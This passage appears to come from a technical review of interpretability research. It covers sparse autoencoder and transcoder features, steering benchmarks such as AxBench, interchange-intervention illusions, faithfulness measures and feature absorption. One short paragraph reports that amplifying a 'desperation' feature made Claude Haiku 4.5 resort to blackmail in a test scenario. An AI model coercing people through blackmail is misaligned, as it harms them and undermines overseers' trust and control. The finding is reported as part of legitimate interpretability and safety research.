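C is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the same logits in the same proportions. If removing it lowers the logit for "France" on one text and the logit for "Japan" on another, the cosine for that pair of texts is close to 0.

An automated search used questions about which country a city is in to choose one group of features, which together let researchers replace the country in the model's answer. Of the 10,632 features active on enough texts, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Depending on the SAE, another 14 to 36 per cent showed some simpler pattern, usually an effect confined to a few directions.

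The other group came from tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed the same sequence earlier. Only three of the 239 features selected in these tasks had a consistent direction, although the features mattered. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating equally large sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

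Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. A feature that helps with copying should have varying effects on the output. The low scores are evidence against using such a feature as a fixed steering vector. They are not evidence for or against a label like "copies the earlier word", because a copying feature and a feature with no coherent role should both have scattered effects. Most features on both lists fitted none of the patterns the method looks for, and the results cover only one layer of one small model.

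### Features that detect and features that act

Researchers usually find a feature by looking at when it is active, then intervene on it to change the model's behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which a feature's activation-based rank did not predict the effect of ablating it. Gemma 2 continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

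They compare two ways of predicting what an edit will do. A linear probe uses past text, estimating how much the answer's log-probability F rises when the feature's activation is higher. The alternative uses the model's gradient, much as Arora and colleagues did when they scored neurons:

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H), over prompts

When two activations always rise together but the model uses only one of them, the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activations shows which one it uses, while a probe trained on the activations doesn't. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text generally can't determine even the sign of an edit's effect when the edit moves the activations in a direction along which the recorded ones don't vary.

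Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks, including factual questions, antonyms and arithmetic. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's figure is low partly because they counted a prediction of no change as an error. The probe also read only the last token, so it missed features that were active earlier in the prompt. The gradient also identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, against three for the activation-based ranking and one for the probe.

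The gradient nearly always predicted the correct sign of the effect when the steering step matched the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount.

A feature's connections to later features can also help predict what will happen when researchers intervene on it, according to *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic. Two features in a cross-layer transcoder were active on "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for the colour codes used in programming. When the model was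 asked for green's code instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The second feature therefore did have a causal role, but its original label was too broad.

Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify it. On a scale where 0 means that the right feature always came first and guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. Adding both improved it to 0.355. The test was small, with ten hand-picked groups, and the best score is still far from 0.

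The same approach singled out one of several features related to desperation. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a scenario that the model normally recognizes as a test and refuses to go along with. Strengthening the other features did not have this effect, and their connections led to features about discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

### AxBench and its critics

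*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other ways of controlling a model. The researchers took 500 labels of Gemma Scope features for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2, and tried to make the models include each labelled concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

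To steer with a feature, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of its direction to the stream, trying 14 strengths per concept. They chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on five others. Steering with features scored 0.165 on average. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, averaged 0.615. A direction computed by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it scored 0.239.

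Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels were part of the problem. But when they used labelled texts to choose the feature that best recognized each concept, the average detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which promote particular words. One input feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it greatly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a layer 22 feature for "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. To find output features, Arad and colleagues strengthen each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes likely to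 produce the words the feature's direction points to. They then drop features that score below a cutoff.

The table gives AxBench scores for two layers of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

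The filter clearly helps, but in layer 31 most of the improvement came before filtering, from other differences in how Arad and colleagues ran the test. Each concept in AxBench comes from a feature's label, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. The filtered score therefore covers only concepts whose features steer well, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all the concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the features' labels with tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so scores from the two sets of labels are not directly comparable. Selecting features without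 the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that many features do what an accurate label would predict.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, to test whether more interpretable features steer better. They scored interpretability by testing written descriptions of features on new texts, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done, and scored steering with AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and about zero among the least sparse.

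Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model, partly because they tried several selections and kept the one that steered best. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after selection. But they compared interpretability with how much each SAE gained from the selection, so it may still be related to how well the selected features steer.

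### When steering leaves normal text behind

A feature can have a causal role and still get a poor steering score, since steering often disrupts the rest of the model. In AxBench, stronger steering always made models worse at following the instruction, whatever the method. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". They set the chosen feature to a fixed value on every token, including the marker at the start of the text. Their SAEs have only about ten active features per token, and ordinary text would rarely, if ever, keep one feature active throughout.

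Some features barely respond even to large changes. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share that didn't respond at any strength tested ranged from 2.7 per cent in layer 20 of a 9-billion-weight model to 46 per cent in layer 36. The researchers had already removed features with almost no effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that selecting features by activation statistics misses some of the best ones for steering.

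It is harder to measure how far steering departs from normal activations. Guo and colleagues calculate that steering edits typically lie almost entirely outside the space spanned by the activations they observed. But they used at most eleven prompts per group, and the differences between eleven activations span at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so almost any edit would lie mostly outside that space. Their result supports the argument that activation data can't predict the effect of an edit, but it doesn't show that the model never reaches such states on other text.

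### Patching through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed by using a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with interchange interventions along a single direction v, which has length one. If x_A and x_B are the activations on two prompts, copying the value along v from A into B gives

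x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Suppose the activations on two prompts are x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and later layers use only the second coordinate. Copying either coordinate or the whole vector from x_A to x_B leaves the output unchanged, because the second coordinate stays at 0. But if v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference in the formula is √2, and x_B′ becomes (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes.

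MLP layers have many directions where this illusion can arise. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so at least 10,240 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a real model whose task was to work out which of two people had received something. They searched for directions whose patching had the desired effect and found one that seemed to encode the order of the two names, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit for the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that held up under further checks, and they argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

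The illusion also affects weight edits. Changing one direction of an MLP layer's activations is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of its weights, so a weight edit can make a model output a new fact even if the layer never stored the old one. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that editing a fact works about as well in layers that don't seem to store it as in layers that do.

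Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and several co-authors disputed the word "illusion" in a reply in January 2024. They argued that reasonable explanations can also meet the definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and tested the directions. An example with two neurons shows why the definition is contentious. Suppose the neurons write equal and opposite vectors to the stream, and both have an activation of 0 on prompt B and 1 on prompt A. The change from B to A is along (1, 1), and it cancels out in the output. A change along (1, −1) would affect the output, but the activations have no component in that direction on either prompt. Adding the two directions gives (2, 0), which lies along the first neuron's axis. Copying that neuron's activation from A to B therefore counts as an illusion, even though the neuron is real and does affect the output,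 with the second neuron cancelling its effect on A.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe their cases as two real effects that cancel. They think this is unlikely to be true in general, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair. One could settle individual cases by looking for text on which one effect changes without the other. If such text exists, the model does use the pathway.

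The safeguard dictionaries have against Sutter and colleagues' recodings also helps here. In the example with two coordinates, a feature along (1, 1)/√2 would reconstruct (1, 0) badly, so training an SAE would not favor it. The safeguard is weaker when researchers steer features far beyond their usual values.

### Neurons and features under the same test

Intervening on a neuron is a cleaner test of whether the model uses a particular unit than intervening on a feature, because the neuron and its output vector belong to the model. Changing the neuron's activation needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues' neuron groups for the Texas question have this advantage. But people assembled each group, so its label needs as much checking as a feature's label. Changing one neuron can also produce effects that the complete computation doesn't have, as the pair of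 cancelling neurons shows.

When each neuron is involved in several concepts, editing a feature tests one concept more cleanly than editing neurons does. In the four-neuron layer, for example, subtracting one direction removed one concept and left the other intact. This works only if the dictionary has found that direction. If the dictionary's direction is slightly off, the edit changes other concepts too, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the model or the dictionary is responsible.

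None of the steering studies above compares features with neurons, and AxBench, which tests a dozen methods, has no neuron baseline. A fair comparison would take its features from the MLP activations of the neurons' own layer, unlike the comparison behind Chen and colleagues' highest figures. It would choose neurons and features by the same gradient score on one set of prompts and test them on another. Its edits would also move the residual stream equally far, because larger edits usually have larger effects. Guo and colleagues matched edit sizes in this way when they compared methods of choosing features, and the features chosen by gradient still had larger effects per unit of edit.

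A comparison between neurons and features should account for the number of adjustable settings, because fifty neurons with separately tuned strengths have much more freedom to produce a desired answer than one feature with one strength. Changing random groups of neurons by the same total amount would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change alone. The comparison should also measure how much each intervention harms answers to unrelated prompts, since changing a neuron with several functions might do more harm than changing a feature.

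Even a fair comparison of steering would not test the other half of Woodward's condition, that the output stays the same when the neurons vary but the feature does not. An SAE makes this easy to test, because any change to the activations at right angles to the feature's row in the encoder leaves the feature's activation the same. If the output changes, the neurons carry something that this feature misses, and the researcher can then check whether the dictionary's other features account for it.

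## What faithfulness tests establish

Changing one feature tests one part of an explanation. To support the whole explanation, researchers usually report that it is "faithful", but they use the word for three different claims. A circuit is faithful by the score defined earlier if it keeps the model's behaviour on the test prompts. A replacement model is faithful if it gives the same outputs as the original. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* calls this observational faithfulness when it holds for every input in some range. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for the claim that the replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Explaining a model by its features usually requires this third claim, but most tests measure behaviour or outputs.

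### A perfect score with a step missing

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so there is no doubt about its steps. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false). Its first layer has four neurons and its second layer has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

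g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they match, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The output i is therefore 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a researcher tests this network only on the eight inputs where c and d differ, and measures how much higher i is on average when a and b differ than when they match. For the full network this gap is 1. The researcher proposes a circuit of e and f and sets g and h to their averages on these inputs, which are 0.5 each. Because g and h always add up to 1 on these inputs, this doesn't change i, and faithfulness is 1. Ablating e and f instead leaves i at 0.5 for every a and b, so completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, but someone relying on the circuit would conclude that the network only checks whether a and b differ. They would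 predict an output of 1 whenever a and b differ, but the network always outputs 0 if c and d match.

Other kinds of ablation give the same circuit different scores. Counterfactual ablation sets the units outside the circuit to the values they have on a partner input, as in an interchange intervention.

| What replaces g and h | Faithfulness of the circuit e, f |
|---|---|
| Their averages over the eight test inputs | 1 |
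| Their averages over all 16 possible inputs | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 |
| Their values on a partner input with a flipped | 1 |
| Their values on a partner input with c flipped | 0 |

The network and the circuit are the same in every row. Replacing g and h with their averages over the test inputs keeps their total at a value that suits those inputs, while zeroing them removes that total. Flipping a doesn't change g or h, so a partner input made this way can't reveal that they matter.

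Zero ablation exposed the missing step, but it can also lower a score just by putting the model into an unnatural state, so it isn't necessarily the best test. The appropriate score depends on the question. The circuit of e and f correctly explains why the network treats two of the test inputs differently, but it doesn't explain what the network computes.

The choice of replacement value matters in language models too. On the public benchmark where Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching, one existing method scores each connection by estimating the effect of replacing its value. When the replacement was an average, the resulting circuits were 0.15 away from perfect faithfulness on Llama 3.1, averaged over five tasks. When it came from a partner example, they were 0.08 away. The difference between the two versions was larger on one set of science questions, 0.28 against 0.11. The benchmark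 also uses partner examples for the final test, so the second version may do better partly because it chooses connections with the same kind of ablation used to test them.

Comparisons between kinds of units seem more stable than the scores themselves. Arora's group still found the smallest circuits in neurons after switching from mean to zero ablation. But a faithfulness score means little without the ablation method and the texts used to compute the averages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that in circuit discovery generally, ablating a circuit shows that the chosen ablation changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but doesn't establish that the behaviour arises only in that circuit. In trained models, for example, the pronoun circuits in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* scored well and then failed on new sentences.

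### How often the outputs match

The share of prompts on which a replacement model gives the same most likely next token as the original varies widely. It was half for the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, who left out easy prompts. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, and its best version reached 59 per cent. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Differences in models, dictionaries and prompts may each explain some of this variation. The prompts may matter because a replacement model can easily match the original where the next word is obvious.

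*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuits for extracting information in the smallest model, and argues that the close match between the replacement model and the original rules out a poor decomposition as the reason. The match does make a crude failure of the transcoders unlikely. But a replacement model can give the right tokens and still lack a step that the original has, so the match alone can't show that the original has no such circuit.

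Another common measure, loss recovered, compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions: with the activations unchanged, with the dictionary's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations ablated. If the losses are 2, 3 and 12, the dictionary has recovered (12 − 3)/(12 − 2), or 90 per cent, of the loss. But the rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen from about 13.5 to 5 per cent. The score also depends on the ablation method. If zero ablation gave the loss of 12 and mean ablation gave 6, the same dictionary would score 75 per cent with mean ablation.

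### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary's reconstruction error might be random noise, or a mix of rare concepts that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B so that, for an activation vector x, Bx was as close as possible to the error, then checked the fit on held-out activations.

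Bx accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear formula accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Large SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues call the part of an SAE's error that a matrix B can predict from the activation x linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. A concept with its own direction that the dictionary hasn't learned yet would show up in the linear part, because a matrix can read that direction off x. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for larger SAEs with the same number of active features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part alone reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, and their features were harder to interpret. This is evidence that part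 of what a model represents can't be described by a few active directions, at least as current SAEs look for them. Predicting the nonlinear error from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it, but choosing better feature activations for a fixed dictionary hardly helped.

A dictionary's training text also affects its errors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 model on clinical text. Their error on clinical text was smaller than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. So some linear error comes from using the dictionary's capacity on other subjects, and training on a narrower range of text can reduce it.

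The reconstruction error also harms the model's predictions, though seemingly no more than is ordinary for an error of its size. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction harmed predictions more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something important. Later work found that the difference disappeared when the comparison moved activations towards other real activations instead. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions probably has little effect on the model, so it was too weak a comparison. Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each increased the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

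### Explanations with large error nodes

Circuit tracing puts whatever the features fail to reconstruct into error nodes, so the local replacement model would match the original even if the dictionary had no features at all. Suppose the logit of the right answer is 5, with 2 coming from features and 3 from error nodes. The graph explains the 2 in terms of features, except where those features are active only because of errors in earlier layers. It doesn't explain the 3, which comes from vectors without labels or incoming edges. So the graph explains at most two-fifths of the logit, and calling it an explanation of the answer would be misleading. The gap would hardly matter if the features contributed 4.8.

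Counting units can understate how much of a circuit is uninterpreted. In the SAE circuits of Arora and colleagues, a feature and an error term each count as one unit. But a feature multiplies a fixed direction by a single number, while an error term in Llama 3.1 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A circuit of 100 units that includes ten error terms therefore contains 40,960 uninterpreted numbers.

Error nodes also make a graph less reliable for predicting the effects of interventions. In the graph, an error node is a fixed vector in the residual stream. In the model, the error depends on the layer's input, so suppressing an early feature changes the errors in later layers. The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that such changes often follow a pattern, although they studied SAEs, not transcoders. A graph that leaves out these changes can predict the wrong effect even when all its features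 are correct.

Experiments on the original model are therefore still necessary, but their results depend on how researchers run them. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph for an acronym, they reversed the sign of each feature instead of setting it to zero, and for each group of features they chose the range of layers that lowered the answer's logit the most. The results are good evidence about which groups affect which others, but they are less useful for judging how much of the answer the features account for, because the researchers chose settings that made the effects large.

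### A transcoder that memorizes

Even with almost no reconstruction error, a transcoder can get its outputs by the wrong steps. Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, constructed a simple case in August 2025. He called the note very preliminary, but its central example is easy to check by hand. The model to imitate replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, which takes two neurons per number:

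y_j = ReLU(x_j) + ReLU(−x_j)

The numbers are mostly zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. When Olah trained transcoders on such lists, they found the right neurons. He then made about 5 per cent of the training examples identical, with a list p that has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are learned numbers. It is active on p and outputs p. The original model has nothing of the kind, since it treats every number separately. The extra feature appears because the training penalizes active features, and it reproduces p with one active feature where the true mechanism needs three. How often p occurred and how strongly the training favoured sparsity together determined whether such features formed.

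With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature gives exactly the right output on p, because p·p = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1. If the first entry of the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the model's output changes only in its first entry, to (0.9, 1, 1). The transcoder's feature instead multiplies all of p by 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, which gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Comparing outputs on p would not reveal this difference, but the Jacobians at p differ. The model's has 1 in the first three diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, whereas the feature's has 1 in all nine entries of the top-left three-by-three block.

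Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

L_J = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Full Jacobians take a lot of compute to calculate, so he multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average up to a constant factor. The memorizing feature largely disappeared, although the directions of some of the remaining features were slightly off.

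Jacobian matching has its own weaknesses. A transcoder can lower the penalty by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian while they are barely active. An exact match also may not be desirable if superposition is real. Suppose a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. Even when only that concept is present, the ten neurons contribute ten terms to the Jacobian. Olah expects one of the resulting directions to matter for the concept, and the nine weaker ones to be side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

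Someone who believes in superposition can therefore attribute to such side effects part of the low Jacobian match that Shabalin and Piotrowski found. But side effects don't as easily explain why features unlike any neuron contributed almost nothing to the match.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder can't differ too much from the model's own steps, because it has to reproduce each layer's true output from that layer's true input. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint. They still have to match every layer's output, but a feature in the first layer can write directly to the output of the tenth, without using anything the model computed in between.

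Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs to their five-neuron network, and it reproduced both layers perfectly. It used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected matching pairs. The transcoder had become a lookup table from inputs to answers. In the real network, the second-layer neuron computes the answer from e, f, g and h, and without it there is no output. An ordinary per-layer transcoder trained on the same network learned a second layer that reads those four neurons.

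The training objective encourages this shortcut. The sparsity penalty applies to every active feature, but letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to it. In Anthropic's design, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one. Four output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. A feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs half the penalty of four features that each compute one step.

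To look for the same effect in language models, Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. They also compared existing transcoders for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. In graphs built from the cross-layer transcoders, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

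Their most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma can recite. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it continues with "sell". The per-layer transcoders had late features that were active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted another such verb, along with features that promoted forms of "sell". The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change occurred in an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features and connected the answer mainly to the first two layers, so its graph looked like pure memorization.

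The evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma is indirect, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows the true steps in those models. They allow that Gemma may look up the licence, and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate steps. The steering result makes that less plausible, since the verb features changed the answer in the expected way on new text too. But it doesn't establish that Gemma normally relies on those features when it recites the licence.

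One reader of the version that the group posted on the forum LessWrong thought that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the tiny network on numbers other than +1 and −1. An author agreed that this would be worth trying but regarded faithfulness as the stronger requirement, since two different ways of multiplying numbers can give the same answer on every input. Another reader suspected that the transcoder had missed one feature in the licence example. The author replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. A third reader had tried, on a Qwen model, something close to the group's preferred remedy, which is a separate penalty for each output vector. It made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers.

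Goodfire's replication includes a case where researchers already knew part of the mechanism. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and Hanna and colleagues had traced this to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder found features with plausible meanings, such as one active just before the latest date in a passage. But that feature promoted much the same range of large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714.

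This could mean the transcoder splits the neurons' rule into many special cases. It could also come from the method, because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation. The researchers say the reason is unclear. The comparison shows why it helps to know the answer in advance, because a reader who saw only the text that activates these features would probably have concluded that the transcoder had found the neurons' rule.

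### Neurons under the same tests

An explanation that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error, because the MLP output is exactly the sum of the neurons' contributions. But the explanations people want include only a few neurons, so they leave a remainder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer of a Gemma model, without any trained correction, the unexplained variance was larger than the total variance of the layer's output, so always predicting the average output would have left less unexplained. Unlike an error node, though, this remainder consists of particular neurons whose activations and weights anyone can inspect.

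Every unit in a neuron circuit belongs to the model, so the circuit can't contain a memorizing unit that the model lacks. It can still leave out a necessary step, as the circuit of e and f does, and the usual way of choosing neurons makes this more likely. In the paired version of Arora and colleagues' method, a neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both partner inputs. For example, e and g both equal 1 on an input to the tiny network where both pairs differ. If the partner input has a flipped, e falls to 0 and gets a positive score. But g stays at 1 and drops out of the circuit, although the answer depends on it just as much. The final test won't detect the omission if the same partner inputs supply the values for ablated units.

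The group's unpaired version would give e and g equal scores here. But it can also give high scores to neurons that are active on nearly every text and are not specific to the task, like the dozen that the group removed by hand.

The linear approximation behind these scores doesn't inflate a circuit's measured faithfulness, because the ablations run on the original model. The arrows between neurons depend more heavily on the approximation. If removing an arrow changes the behaviour, the connection matters on the sentences tested, but the approximation may still be wrong about how one neuron affects the other.

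## Whether there is one right set of features

Researchers can train dictionaries on the same layer of the same model and get different features, depending on how many features they allow, how strongly they penalize active ones and which random weights they start from. Sceptics conclude that a dictionary reflects its training as well as the model. If a model had one right set of features, a good method should find it whatever the researchers chose, or at least get closer to it as dictionaries grew.

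### Features that split and features with gaps

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, broad features often divide into narrower ones, in what is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This need not be a problem, since a coarse description and a detailed one can both be accurate.

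Feature absorption is a more serious problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example in which a dictionary has one feature for tokens that start with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose "lion" adds 1 to the activations along a "starts with L" direction s, and 1 along a perpendicular direction l for everything else about lions. If both features are active, the sparsity penalty counts 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature with the direction (s + l)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the "starts with L" direction, and the separate "starts with L" feature stays off for "lion".

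The label "starts with L" is then correct for every token on which the feature is active, but the feature is inactive on some tokens that start with L. Someone who ablated the feature and found that the model could still spell "lion" might wrongly conclude that the model uses a different mechanism to spell that word.

Larger dictionaries make this worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, found that absorption increased in every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine features together. Scores for how well a written description fits a feature generally rose with size, even though the features became less complete.

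Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps directly. They collected texts that activate a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In a million-feature dictionary for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, 82 of 1,347 highly interpretable features (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new texts. But the test left out nearly four-fifths of the dictionary, because those features were too rare or stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own example texts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

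### Too small or too big

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained SAEs of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features of the larger SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one. Adding one of these usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because it supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. Adding a feature that already had a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

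The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that were new compared with the SAE with 768. One of the new features is active on the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

This result alone doesn't count against a right set of features, since a small dictionary would be expected to miss things. The evidence from large dictionaries is a bigger problem for the idea. Leask and colleagues took the output directions of an SAE with 49,152 features and trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on them. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked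 the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

The sparsity penalty can explain why large dictionaries contain features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can describe this, using two for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, needs only one, so the penalty favours it even though the model has no unit for "blue square". Small dictionaries leave concepts out, so there may be no dictionary size that avoids both problems.

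The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the components of "Einstein" may leave out something specific to Einstein. Later layers could also respond to the whole "Einstein" direction, which would make it a sensible unit for explaining those layers. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The same data and a different seed

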